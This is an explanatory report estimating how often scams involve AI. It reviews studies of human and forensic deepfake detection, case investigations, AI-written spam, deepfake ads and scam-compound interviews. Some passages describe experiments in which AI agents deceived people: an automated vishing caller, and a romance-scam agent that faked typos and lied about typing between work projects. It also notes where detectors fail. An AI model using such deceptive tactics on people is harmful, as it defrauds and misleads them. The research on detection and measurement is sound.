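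*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes an experiment in which an AI phone system called 240 people who were playing a company secretary. Each received three calls without knowing the callers were AI. Before revealing this, the researchers asked whether anything about the caller's voice or manner of speaking had stood out, and 30% described it as somewhat or very unusual. After the reveal, the researchers asked when, if ever, participants had begun to suspect AI. 82% said they had suspected it immediately or after a few exchanges, and fewer than 4% said never.

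Part of the gap between 30% and 82% comes from the questions, since a person can suspect AI without finding the voice itself unusual. The system's delays and interruptions may also have made people suspicious. In a quarter of the calls it took more than 2.1 seconds on average to answer, and it sometimes interrupted people. Participants may also have remembered more suspicion than they had felt. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it had no human callers. If the researchers had told people that a human caller was AI, many might also have said they had suspected it all along.

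*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 22 participants spent seven days texting on WhatsApp with two partners, a trained person and an AI agent. They thought the study was about how relationships form online. The agent used tactics from real romance scams, split its messages into short bursts and added typing errors. Some participants briefly suspected it, but nearly all of them accepted its explanations. One asked whether their partner was using AI to write and believed the reply that he was typing between work projects. Participants trusted the AI partner more than the human one, and 46% installed an app it recommended, compared with 18% for the human partner.

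When the researchers revealed that one of the two partners had been AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. The paper attributes this mostly to hindsight bias, meaning that people reinterpreted small oddities after the reveal. That explanation seems incomplete, because hindsight bias can make people feel they knew all along but doesn't explain how they picked the right partner. Random guessing would produce 20 or more correct answers only about once in 16,000 attempts, so the participants must have picked up on real differences during the week without acting on them.

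So victims who think back may recognize some AI that they missed at the time. But they would have much less to go on than these participants, who knew that AI was involved and had a human partner for comparison. A scam victim knows only that the other person lied, and human scammers also give evasive answers and make odd mistakes. None of the three experiments tested people who knew they had been deceived but had to work out whether AI was involved. The experiments therefore don't show how often victims of purely human scams later blame AI, which is the false-alarm rate needed to interpret the survey.

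### Age, training, confidence and familiarity

Age makes no consistent difference. Barrington and colleagues found no age effect among listeners aged 18 to 77. Jones and Bergen found no age effect that held in both of their samples, and no consistent benefit from frequent chatbot use. Müller and Choong found no age trend either, although *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) notes that older players did worse in the earlier version of their game. In Lewis and colleagues' experiment, older people were slightly better at picking out the deepfake after a warning. Younger people and those who already knew about deepfakes were more likely to report something odd, whether or not a deepfake was present. If the same is true of scam victims, younger ones will report AI more often without being better at recognizing it.

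Training helps a little at best. Müller and Choong's players learned the right answer after every clip, and accuracy rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% among those who had played more than 15. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, found that people were 62.2% accurate in experiments that tried to improve detection. In *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022), advice on what to look for helped people catch a larger share of fakes but made them less accurate on real pictures. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, listeners' brain responses to synthetic speech changed after brief training, but their judgments did not improve. The nine of Bhatti and colleagues' 22 listeners who had taken part in cybersecurity awareness programs still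 got an average of 9.6 of the 16 clips wrong.

People's confidence also doesn't help much in identifying who is right. Viewers in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* were equally confident whether or not they were correct, and confidence was unrelated to success in Lewis and colleagues' study. Asking Gallup's respondents how sure they were would probably not have separated correct answers from incorrect ones.

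Scammers who clone voices often imitate relatives, but the evidence on whether familiarity helps people detect fakes is mixed. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, a systematic review by Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), lists familiarity with the person shown among the factors that affect detection. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?*, participants rejected only 9.6% of genuine clips of people they knew of, a much lower false-alarm rate than in most of the other studies. But Lewis and colleagues found that viewers who were very familiar with Tom Cruise were no better at spotting the fake. Knowing an actor from films is also quite different from knowing your own child's voice, and a parent might notice things that none of these participants could. However, the parent would also be frightened, and the scammer can explain a strange voice by saying that their child has been hurt.

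### What the experiments suggest about scam victims

The laboratory error rates can't apply directly to Gallup's respondents. If victims had mistaken real material for AI 33% of the time, the rate Barrington and colleagues measured, and recognized AI 61% of the time, at least a third would have answered yes even if no scammer had used AI, but only 12% did. Respondents must have been much more reluctant to say "AI" than people in experiments, which reduces false alarms but also makes people miss more of the AI they encounter.

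Signal detection theory, a standard way of analyzing such judgments, can give a rough idea of how far sensitivity would fall. It assumes that every clip sounds artificial to some degree, that these impressions follow bell curves with the same spread for real and fake clips, and that the listener says "fake" above a certain threshold. The distance between the two curves, called d′, measures the listener's ability to tell real from fake. It equals z(sensitivity) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into the matching position on a standard bell curve. For Barrington and colleagues' listeners, d′ is 0.27 − (−0.45), or about 0.72. If these listeners raised their threshold until their false-alarm rate fell to 5% (z = −1.64), the z for sensitivity would be −1.64 + 0.72 = −0.92, which corresponds to a sensitivity of 18%.

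The last column of this table repeats the calculation for the other studies.

| Study and material | AI recognized | Real called AI | AI recognized if false alarms were 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, voice clones | 61% | 33% | 18% |
| Lavan and colleagues, voice clones (second experiment) | 42% | 38% | 6% |
| Lavan and colleagues, generic AI voices (first experiment) | 59% | 19% | 29% |
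| Müller and Choong, 138 speech systems | 71% | 36% | 23% |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, video | 72% | 21% | 40% |

These figures are approximations based on group averages, and the 5% false-alarm rate is an assumption, but they show why a recognition rate of 60% or 70% in an experiment is compatible with a far lower rate among victims. The 6% sensitivity can't describe Gallup's respondents as a whole, because with a 5% false-alarm rate at most 6% of them could have said yes, and more than that did. Most of the AI in their scams must have been easier to recognize than Lavan and colleagues' clones, or respondents had a false-alarm rate above 5%, or they had other evidence.

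Victims might do better than the table suggests, mainly because other evidence can reveal a fake they didn't notice. For example, a celebrity may disown an advertisement, or a bank investigator may mention a cloned voice. Real scams also last longer than a five-second clip. But phone lines remove some of the detail in a voice, victims are concentrating on the supposed emergency or investment, and Gallup's sample leaves out people who noticed the fake in time and kept their money.

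For deepfakes in the narrow sense, a sensitivity of roughly 15% to 40% seems plausible. For AI involvement in the broad sense it is probably lower, perhaps 12% to 30%, because many scams are conducted in writing and people are bad at recognizing AI-written text. The observed share rules out anything much below 12%. Specificity is harder to pin down. It must be at least about 88% to fit the observed share, and it is unlikely to be close to 100% because people in experiments often doubt real recordings, so 90% to 97% is a reasonable guess. At a sensitivity of 25%, the survey undercounts AI in the broad sense if specificity is above about 90%, which covers nearly all of that range. If false alarms were only slightly more common, most of the yes answers would be mistaken, and no experiment so far has measured how often victims of human scammers wrongly blame AI.

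## Whether investigators can establish AI use after a scam

Many scams leave no recording for investigators to examine, and police can usually pursue a fraud without knowing how the scammer produced a voice or a message. If investigators routinely established whether scammers had used AI, researchers could use their files to measure how often victims judge this correctly, and so estimate the sensitivity and specificity that Gallup's survey lacks.

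### What evidence survives

Suppose a woman gets a call from someone who sounds like her grandson, sends $4,000 for his bail, and learns an hour later that he had been at work all day. Her phone shows a number and the length of the call, and her bank has a record of the payment. Investigators can follow the money and try to trace the number, but unless someone recorded the call, her memory is the only evidence of whether the voice was synthetic.

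Written scams leave more evidence than phone calls because victims can keep emails and chat histories. These records show what the scammer sent, but not whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. A deepfake advertisement may stay online long enough for someone to save a copy, but a live video call usually leaves no more evidence than a phone call does.

In a July 2026 notice about scammers who impersonate its complaint center, the FBI asks victims for the scammer's contact details, the means of communication, payment records and a description of what happened. It doesn't list recordings or saved video, so an investigator who reads such a complaint starts with the victim's own account. The FBI also warns in the notice that AI-generated content is "often difficult to identify".

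Phone companies and law enforcement hold most recordings of scam calls, according to *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026). Researchers therefore have little material for building tools that work on such calls. Raza classified 438 papers on deepfake detection from 2017 to 2025. Of the 389 that addressed a particular threat, 71% dealt with fake video of public figures and 28.5% with audio. Almost all of the audio papers tested detectors on prepared recordings rather than live phone conversations.

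### Why police and banks seldom need to know

A prosecutor has to show that the accused deceived someone to get money, and it generally doesn't matter whether a person or a program supplied the voice. Ferraro told a Senate committee that "if it is illegal without AI, it is illegal with AI" (*Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro*, 2026). For example, in August 2023 Hong Kong police arrested nine people suspected of using stolen identities and a face-swapping program to apply for online loans, and the suspected offense was "conspiracy to defraud", according to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024.

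Bank accounts and phone numbers can lead police to a suspect and perhaps to the money, but the scammer's voice probably can't. Voice analysis also requires a scarce expert. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (Malinka, Firc and colleagues, 2026) reports that only three people in the Czech Republic routinely compared speakers for criminal cases. Few police forces would use an examiner's time on a loss of $500, the median in Gallup's survey. The best evidence of AI use may be on a suspect's computer, if it contains cloning software and recordings of the victim's grandson, but police can search it only after they have found the suspect.

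Banks have some reason to look for AI. Ferraro notes that the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) has warned financial institutions that deepfakes and generative AI may contribute to fraud. A bank can examine a face-swapped photograph that someone submits to open an account. But when a customer transfers money after a phone call, the bank sees a payment by its real customer and learns of a suspicious voice only if the customer mentions it. In such scams, a bank's record of AI use would mostly reflect the victim's judgment, so it couldn't serve as an independent check.

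Hong Kong's police have kept separate statistics on deepfake fraud since 2023 and had counted three cases by the end of May 2024. In the first 11 months of 2023 alone, they received 31,843 reports of technology crime, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Deepfake scams may have been that rare in Hong Kong at the time, or police may have recorded them only when the AI was obvious. Any count of confirmed cases is limited in this way, because it can't show which explanation is right.

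### How forensic detection works

An analyst who has a recording can look for traces that a generator left in the file. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi et al., 2026) describes one such trace. Many image generators enlarge a small internal representation step by step, which can leave regular patterns in the image's fine detail. Software can measure these patterns, and most automatic detectors learn patterns like them from large sets of real and fake examples.

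Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at Berkeley who worked on the voice-clone experiments by Barrington and colleagues, prefers to identify specific artifacts, which he can show a jury instead of asking it to trust a computer's score. In Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, he explains that his company, GetReal, looks for artifacts that many generators share and that remain measurable after someone has resized or recompressed the file.

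Analysts also look for inconsistencies, such as lips that don't match the speech or shadows that fall in the wrong direction. Farid has helped develop ways to measure the slight changes in skin color as the heart pumps blood through a face. An AI avatar doesn't show these changes, according to a New York Times profile of him excerpted in UCLA Faculty Association's *Fake?* (2026).

The most convincing evidence is often outside the file. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025), analysts searched the web for original versions of suspicious clips and for reports by professional fact-checkers. If a politician's lips move differently in the original interview, the clip was altered. This method works best for public figures, since a faked call from somebody's grandson has no original to find.

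Some files also carry information about their origin. Content Credentials are cryptographically signed records that a camera or program can attach to a file, and Google's SynthID is an imperceptible watermark that a generator adds to its output. A watermark is strong evidence of AI use, but a missing one is little evidence that AI wasn't used, because these schemes are voluntary and, as Deshmukh and colleagues point out, a lot of unmarked material is already circulating.

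Phone networks and messaging apps compress sound and video, which removes some of the detail that detectors rely on. Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, tested a detector that uses 36 properties of a voice. Compression raised its equal error rate from 9.5% to 23.5%. (This is the error rate when a detector is set to miss fakes and wrongly flag real recordings at the same rate.) A simpler detector that used only the four properties that held up best was less accurate before compression but more stable, and its equal error rate rose from 17.0% to 22.9%.

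Compression can cause false alarms as well as hide fakes. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* that two AI-based compression methods mainly made detectors worse at recognizing genuine speech at low data rates. A detector could therefore mistake a poor-quality recording of a human scammer for AI. Every detection method is less reliable on short clips because they contain less material to measure, and a detector trained on older generators may not recognize the traces of a new one.

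### How detectors perform on media in circulation

Detectors do much better on research collections than on material from the internet. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) lists one video detector that scores around 99% on two standard collections and about 80% on one gathered online. Each score is an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen fake video as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 50%.

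Chandra and colleagues collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possibly AI-made in 2024, mostly through the free checking service TrueMedia.org. They tested 22 commercial detection systems. The table gives their main results for the best system in each medium. The last column is calculated from the published precision (the share of flagged items that were fake), the share of fakes detected and the numbers of real and fake items.

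| Material | Accuracy | Fakes detected | Real items called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 78% | 77% | about 21% |
| Audio | 89% | 84% | about 7% |
| Images | 82% | 71% | about 1% |

The free detectors did far worse without retraining. The best video detector caught half the fakes and flagged 31% of the real videos as fake, and one audio detector labeled everything fake. Retraining on part of the collection raised the best video detector's accuracy from 60% to 75%. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) later reported 81% accuracy on the images with a simple open-source method. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that audits of commercial tools on real political deepfakes and blind tests of public detection websites have also found weaker results outside the laboratory.

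The audio result is probably too favorable. When the analysts couldn't trace a recording to a source, they labeled it fake only if it had another suspicious feature and at least two commercial detectors called it fake. Chandra and colleagues adopted this rule because they consider it impossible to tell an AI voice from a highly skilled human impersonator by sound alone. But it means the detectors were tested partly against labels they had helped determine. The analysts also left out anything they couldn't label, so the test excludes the hardest cases.

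Chandra and colleagues estimate that trained analysts would be at least 90% accurate on this material. They base this on a second review of a sample of the labels, in which the reviewer disagreed with fewer than 10%. But two analysts can agree and both be wrong, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than a test on clips of known origin.

False alarms matter as much here as in the survey. Suppose police ran the best commercial video system on 1,000 saved videos from scams, 100 of them deepfakes. At the rates in the table, it would flag 77 deepfakes and about 189 genuine videos, so roughly seven in ten flagged videos would be genuine. Ordinary scam videos may be easier to judge than the clips used to measure those rates, which people had already found suspicious. Still, a positive result would justify further investigation but would not establish that a video is a deepfake.

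A detector can have high accuracy and still have this problem, as human listeners can. Deshmukh and colleagues compared 36 image detectors on 100 difficult pictures, 79 of them fake, so a program that called every picture fake would have scored 79%. They also found that some detectors ranked pictures well by how suspicious they were but used a poor cutoff for calling one fake.

Newer generators make detection harder still. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) used seven recent generators to make 2,420 five-second clips of people speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. The best of nine detectors had an AUC of 69.7% and an equal error rate of 36%, compared with an AUC of 89.9% on an earlier collection. Another detector's AUC fell from 94.3% to 49.8%, which is no better than guessing.

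Outdated training data seems to explain much of this, since all nine detectors were trained on a dataset published in 2019. When Shykula and colleagues retrained the best one on clips from one of the new generators, its AUC rose to at least 93% for three of the four commercial generators, but retraining it on clips from a different generator lowered its average AUC. The test mainly shows how quickly detectors go out of date. Most of the seven generators came out in November 2025 or later, so few of the scams in Gallup's survey could have involved them.

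Software can also detect fakes that people can't tell from real videos. Viewers called clips from one of the generators fake 25% of the time, about as often as they called real videos fake (24%), yet three of the detectors had AUCs of about 80% or more on the same kind of clip.

### What trained examiners can establish

Voice examiners in criminal cases usually assess whether the person in a disputed recording is the suspect. They compare the recording with a genuine sample of the suspect's voice and report a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 30 means that the similarities are 30 times more probable if the same person spoke in both recordings than if two people did. The ratio isn't a test for synthetic speech, and a good clone will get a high ratio because it resembles the person's voice.

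Malinka and colleagues tested two practicing examiners on real and cloned voices of public figures. Listening without their usual tools, they correctly identified as synthetic 84% of the Czech sentences from fully synthetic recordings made with YourTTS, an open-source system from 2022, but only 63% of those made with ElevenLabs in 2024. One examiner labeled all 16 sentences from the untouched genuine recordings correctly but identified only 4 of the 16 ElevenLabs sentences as synthetic. The other identified all 16 ElevenLabs sentences but also called 11 of the 16 genuine sentences synthetic. Neither was highly confident about any wrong answer.

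The first of these examiners then analyzed 20 Czech recordings with the tools used in real cases, knowing that some were synthetic. The examiner suspected all eight recordings with YourTTS speech and none of the four genuine ones, but did not mention possible synthesis for two of the four recordings made entirely with ElevenLabs. Those two had likelihood ratios of 14.9 and 32.7, within the genuine recordings' range of 3.1 to 388. Three of the four recordings with a single ElevenLabs sentence also raised no suspicion. With one examiner and so few recordings, the study can't show how often examiners miss synthetic speech in casework, but its recordings were much cleaner than a typical phone call.

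A likelihood ratio could still help investigators in a family-emergency scam. If the real grandson could show he was at work, a high ratio would suggest a clone, because few strangers sound that much like him. But investigators would need a recording of the call, and some clones don't score highly. One of the four ElevenLabs recordings had a ratio of 0.002.

Malinka and colleagues recommend that examiners use a detector's score only if they have tested the detector under conditions like those of the case, including language, recording channel and noise level, and otherwise report the recording's origin as inconclusive. By that standard, findings about many scam calls would probably be inconclusive even if someone had recorded the calls.

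Public statements about experts' abilities are sometimes stronger than this evidence supports. Michael Machtinger, a deputy assistant director of the FBI's Cyber Division, told the Wall Street Journal that AI-made communications can look official and legitimate to "even the most trained individuals", according to Malwarebytes' *Americans lost nearly $900 million to AI-powered scams, FBI says* (2026). He was describing how convincing a message can look to its recipient, not what a laboratory can find in a file.

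In a June 2026 New York Times profile, *The World’s Leading Deepfake Expert No Longer Trusts His Own Eyes*, Farid had lost trust in his unaided eyesight but was still confident that he could solve almost any case with his methods. He complained that each investigation takes time. The headline is easy to misread, and Winters (2026), in *The AI Deception Machine*, cited the profile to the Senate as evidence that leading experts "can no longer distinguish AI-generated material from reality". Farid sells detection services, so he has an interest in sounding confident. Even if he is right, very few victims' cases will reach someone like him.

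### Three cases with very different evidence

If a survey asked the targets of the following three scams whether AI was used, they would probably all answer "yes", but the evidence for those answers differs greatly.

AI use is best supported in the Arup fraud. Fortune (2024) reports that an employee made 15 transfers and discovered the deception by checking with the firm's UK head office. That check exposed the impersonation but not the method. An early report, the Guardian's *Company worker in Hong Kong pays out £20m in deepfake video call* (2024), describes a police superintendent, Baron Chan, as "speculating" that the fraudster had used AI. Chan is more definite in Hong Kong Free Press (2024), saying that the scammers had taken video and audio of the impersonated staff from YouTube and imitated their voices with deepfake technology.

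By June 2024 the Hong Kong government had reported that police, after investigating, "believed" the fraudsters had generated the meeting in advance from public clips of the chief financial officer. The employee had not interacted with anyone in it. This fits The Standard's early account, in which the employee remembered a "CFO" who mostly gave instructions and ended the meeting in a hurry. *British engineering giant Arup revealed as $25 million deepfake scam victim* reports that Arup confirmed to CNN that "fake voices and images were used".

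None of these accounts mentions a forensic test. If police matched the meeting to public clips, they must have had some of the footage or a good description of it, but the government didn't specify which in its reply. The finding is credible because the police and the company agree, and the method explains why the employee couldn't converse with the supposed colleagues. But it depended on circumstances most victims don't share, namely a loss large enough to justify a thorough investigation and an impersonated executive with videos online.

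The evidence is much weaker in the case of a Pennsylvania lawyer who received a call in February 2020 from someone claiming to be his son. The caller asked for $9,000 in bail money, and the lawyer nearly wired it before his real son phoned. Ferraro, who calls this the earliest example he knows of, says only that the lawyer heard "what he believed was" an AI clone. The son's call proved that the first caller was an impostor, but Ferraro cites no recording, analysis or arrest that would show whether the impostor used AI.

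Cloning a private person's voice was also harder then. Vijay Balasubramaniyan, head of the voice-security company Pindrop, says in AARP's *AI Makes It Next to Impossible to Detect Scams. Now What?* that a scammer needed 20 hours of recordings to clone a voice eight years ago and needs three seconds now. Scammers posed as relatives in trouble long before voice cloning, so if cloning still took anywhere near 20 hours of recordings in early 2020, a human impostor is the more likely explanation.

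Even Farid relied partly on inference when he described a call as a voice-clone attack. He told Scientific American that a lawyer he was working with received a call from his number, in his voice, about a sensitive case. The lawyer became suspicious and called him back. Farid is better placed than most people to judge, but the evidence he gives is the lawyer's impression and the fact that Farid himself hadn't made the call.

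Ron O'Brien, a 65-year-old communications executive from the Boston area, had much more contact with his scammers. In May 2025 he applied for a $300,000-a-year job after receiving an unsolicited email. According to AARP, he had a text interview on WhatsApp, a 30-minute phone interview and then a video call. O'Brien concluded the text interviewer was a chatbot because it commented on his answers and asked him to say more. He decided the phone interviewer was a bot too, because it was "incredibly responsive" and made no mistakes.

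O'Brien may well be right, since the technology for both was available in 2025 and he had studied AI after losing his previous job. But a competent human interviewer also responds to what a candidate says and asks for more. An examiner could analyze a recording of the phone interview, whereas the WhatsApp messages would look much the same whether a person or AI wrote them. The scammers hung up during the video call after O'Brien accidentally sent them a text, meant for his wife, saying it looked like a scam. He apparently lost no money, so the police have little reason to find out who or what interviewed him.

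## What scammers' own messages, ads and operations show about AI use

Researchers can also look for AI in the emails scammers send, the ads they buy and the accounts given by people who have worked for them. This evidence doesn't depend on victims noticing the AI. But it covers all scam attempts, whereas Gallup's 12% covers only the small fraction that cost an American household money.

### AI-written spam

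The most widely quoted figure of this kind, that AI writes half of all spam, comes from a study by Wei Hao, Asaf Cidon and colleagues at Columbia University and the University of Chicago, with the email-security company Barracuda Networks. Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, calls it the first academic work to quantify AI's role in spam and phishing. The researchers analyzed hundreds of thousands of unsolicited and malicious emails sent from February 2022 to April 2025. They estimated that in April 2025 AI generated 51% of the spam but only 14% of the business email compromise (BEC) messages, in which a fraudster typically poses as an executive and asks an employee to send a payment.

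Nobody can reliably label such emails by reading them, so the researchers used their dates. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and they assumed that people had written practically every email sent before then. Any older email that a detector flagged as AI-generated counted as a false alarm, which gave the researchers a false-alarm rate on real malicious email. They also generated their own AI emails to measure how many the detectors caught. All three detectors showed a steady increase in AI-written email after ChatGPT's release. The 51% and 14% come from the most precise of the three, and the researchers regard both as minimum estimates.

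Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) explains the check on older emails but doesn't give the resulting false-alarm rate. If the detector caught all the AI emails but also flagged 5% of the human ones, the correction formula would put the true AI share at about 48% instead of 51% for spam, and about 9.5% instead of 14% for BEC. Any AI emails the detector missed would raise both figures. The spam result is therefore fairly robust, unless human-written spam has changed so much since 2022 that the old false-alarm rate no longer applies.

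The AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than the others, but they didn't convey more urgency. Hao and colleagues concluded that scammers were mainly using AI to improve their writing and had not changed their tactics. Some of the emails were reworded versions of a single message, which Barracuda interprets as tests of which wording gets past filters and attracts more clicks. A scammer who sends 10,000 AI-written variants adds 10,000 emails to the AI total, so the share of spammers who use AI could be well below 51%.

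Barracuda goes beyond the data when it says that AI probably wrote most of the email in the average junk folder. The spam study covered only emails that Barracuda had detected, mostly in countries where English is widely spoken. Any security vendor's count depends on its customers, what its software catches and what it classifies as an attack. Vendors also profit from alarm, and Barracuda ends its post by recommending AI-based email security, which it sells. The study is still better evidence than most vendor statistics because it has academic authors and a method that other researchers can examine. When a vendor reports a rise in "AI attacks" without explaining its method, readers can't tell whether scammers used more AI, the vendor gained customers or its detector became more sensitive.

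### From messages sent to money lost

Cidon explains in Columbia Magazine's *The Deepfake Scam Era Is Upon Us. Here’s How to Get Ready* (2026) that phishing emails and texts don't fool most people but still make money because they are so cheap to send. AI's share of scam emails would equal its share of successful email scams only if AI-written and human-written emails were equally likely to lead to a loss.

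If AI writes 51% of scam emails and those emails are twice as likely to succeed as human-written ones, AI accounts for 68% of the successful scams. If they are a tenth as likely to succeed, the share is 9%. It matches Gallup's 12% when they are about an eighth as likely. A difference that large is possible if scammers use AI mostly for bulk messages that hardly anyone answers and write the carefully targeted ones themselves. The lower AI share in BEC is consistent with this. A lot of spam is also just advertising, which doesn't lead to a scam.

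AI phishing emails seem to do no worse than human-written ones when the targeting is equally good. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) tested phishing emails on 101 participants. Emails by human experts and fully automated AI emails both had a click-through rate of 54%, compared with 56% for AI emails with some human help and 12% for a control group of ordinary scam emails. However, the AI system personalized each message with information it had found online about the participant, which most spammers don't do. Clicking a link is also a much smaller step than sending money.

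In the week-long texting experiment in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, ten participants installed an app for their AI partner and four did for their human one, which suggests that AI might even be more persuasive than people. But these numbers are small, and the AI recommended a productivity app while the human partners recommended a puzzle app, which may explain part of the difference. The human partners also had only six hours of training, whereas real scammers may have months of practice.

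The BEC figure of 14% doesn't corroborate Gallup's 12%, although the two are close, because BEC messages mostly target companies and Gallup asked about money that households lost.

### Deepfake ads on Meta

Ads provide some of the clearest evidence that scammers aimed deepfakes at American consumers in 2025. *Meta Awash in Deepfake Scam Ads* (October 2025), by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, examined the biggest spenders in Meta's public archive of political ads over four periods, the longest of which ran from April 3 to July 1, 2025. It classified an advertiser as a scammer if the advertiser met at least two of five criteria, such as offering a government benefit that fact-checkers had identified as fake, or having multiple complaints from people who said they were scam victims.

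The Tech Transparency Project found 63 such advertisers, which had run more than 150,600 political ads and paid Meta $49 million. That sum covers all the political ads they had ever run, with or without deepfakes. The project says only that "some" of the ads used deepfake videos and doesn't give a number or a dollar amount. One advertiser, which offered "free" political merchandise that came with a paid subscription, was already buying a lot of Facebook ads by March 2020. Another with a similar offer spent more than $2.3 million in the 90 days to July 1. Six accounts that promoted an investment newsletter spent more than $3.4 million in roughly the same period. The researchers don't identify a deepfake in any of the ads they describe from these eight accounts.

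Deepfake ads can also be cheap. An advertiser paid between $2,500 and $3,000 for one in which President Trump appeared to promise every American $5,000, and its estimated audience was more than a million users. The video matched a speech he gave in the White House Rose Garden on April 2, but the words didn't match the transcript. Comparison with a transcript also showed that another ad had altered Elon Musk's appearance on a podcast.

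Even so, someone who lost money after watching such a video might not mention the video in a survey. The ads led to websites, and some of those led to phone calls. One ad, which used images of Trump and a voiceover to promote a spending card for people on Medicare, sent visitors to an online chat with "Emily". Whatever the researchers typed, Emily told them they qualified and gave them a number to call. Emily could have been an AI chatbot, but a fixed script could have given the same replies. A victim who paid during the phone call may remember the person on the phone far better than the ad.

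The archived ads show that Americans encountered deepfake scams on a large scale in 2025, but not how many viewers lost money or what share of scam losses began with such an ad. Once ads stop running, the archive keeps only the political ones, so researchers can't use it to count older scam ads for other products, such as fake investments endorsed by a celebrity.

### Inside scam operations

Some of the strongest evidence of routine AI use comes from people who worked in scam compounds. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* draws on interviews between 2022 and 2025 with 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations, mainly in Southeast Asia. In these scams, an operator builds an online relationship with the victim over weeks or months, and colleagues then steer the victim into fake cryptocurrency investments. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of human trafficking.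 The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

The researchers added questions about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said their operations used ChatGPT every day. Operators pasted in a rough draft and asked for a particular style, such as that of an "upper-class professional". They also had it translate messages and write replies based on a victim's chat history. At least three-quarters of the 34 also described fake faces or voices, including face swaps in short video calls meant to prove that the person in the photographs was real. Fewer than 35% described newer practices, such as using AI to write to several victims at once.

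None of the insiders described a scam that AI ran from beginning to end. They said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found victims and gained their trust, and senior scammers then took over to extract the money. A typical victim was therefore texting a person who used AI to translate and edit messages. This counts as AI involvement in the broad sense, but the victim would have had little chance of noticing it.

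The 34 interviewees answered unanimously, but they weren't a random sample. The researchers found them through aid organizations, survivor networks and existing contacts, and some may have worked for the same company. Their answers also describe workplaces rather than individual scams. Video calls were rare, so a compound could use face swaps routinely while most of its victims never saw one. But an operator who uses ChatGPT every day and writes to someone for weeks will almost certainly use it for some of those messages.

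### Reports from AI developers

Once AI companies have identified scammers' accounts, they can see what the scammers asked their models to do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes two scam networks that very likely operated from Cambodia.

One scam operation targeted Indonesian men with ads for a fake dating service. The ads led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to Telegram, where human operators and automated messages continued the conversation. A "mentor" then used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressuring them to pay for a series of tasks. The scammers also used ChatGPT to help run the business, including maintaining the website, analyzing their accounts and producing daily reports on how much they hoped to take from each target.

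The other network offered to help people recover money they had lost to scammers. Its members posed as US law firms and as the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. They used ChatGPT most often to translate messages to and from their targets, sometimes asking for "American English" or the style of a lawyer. They also used it to make a fake membership card for the New York State Bar Association. The FBI has issued a public warning about this scam, so it is one of the better-documented cases of hidden AI use against Americans.

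OpenAI's other cases are similar. Its *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks that probably originated in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria and used ChatGPT for scripts, impersonation and translation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that such groups were adding AI to their existing ways of working rather than building new ones around it. In August 2026, OpenAI banned accounts from another network, which TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* places in Poipet, Cambodia. Its members ran romance, investment and gambling scams and impersonated police. Bîzgă's *OpenAI shuts down ChatGPT accounts used by organized scam networks* (2026) reports that they used ChatGPT to invent personas, translate conversations and write promotional material. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers became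 more productive with AI in late 2025, including at researching and manipulating their targets, but it covers cyberattacks in general.

These reports show what scammers do with AI, but they can't show how many scammers use it. OpenAI finds scammers through their use of its models, so every case involves AI. It doesn't see scammers who use another company's model or no AI. It also can't verify how much money the scammers it finds have made. The dating network's prompts suggest that it had hundreds of targets at a time and made thousands of dollars a day, but scammers may exaggerate in their own reports.

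OpenAI concludes that AI-generated content alone didn't appear to determine how successful these operations were, and that targeted ads seem to have mattered a lot for the dating scam. As an AI developer, OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion, but the finding fits the spam study, where AI improved the writing and left the tactics mostly unchanged.

### What victims could have noticed

The table arranges some of these uses by how much of the AI's work reaches the victim.

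| Use of AI | Source | What the victim encounters | What might reveal the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake of a politician in an ad | Tech Transparency Project | The deepfake | Visible flaws, a public denial |
| Face swap in a short video call | *Love, Lies, and Language Models* | The altered face | Visible flaws |
| Chatbot posing as a receptionist | OpenAI | The chatbot's messages | Instant or odd replies |
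| Translating and polishing messages | *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, OpenAI | The finished text | Very little |
| Forged membership card | OpenAI | An image of the card | Flaws in the image |
| Daily reports on targets | OpenAI | Nothing | Nothing |

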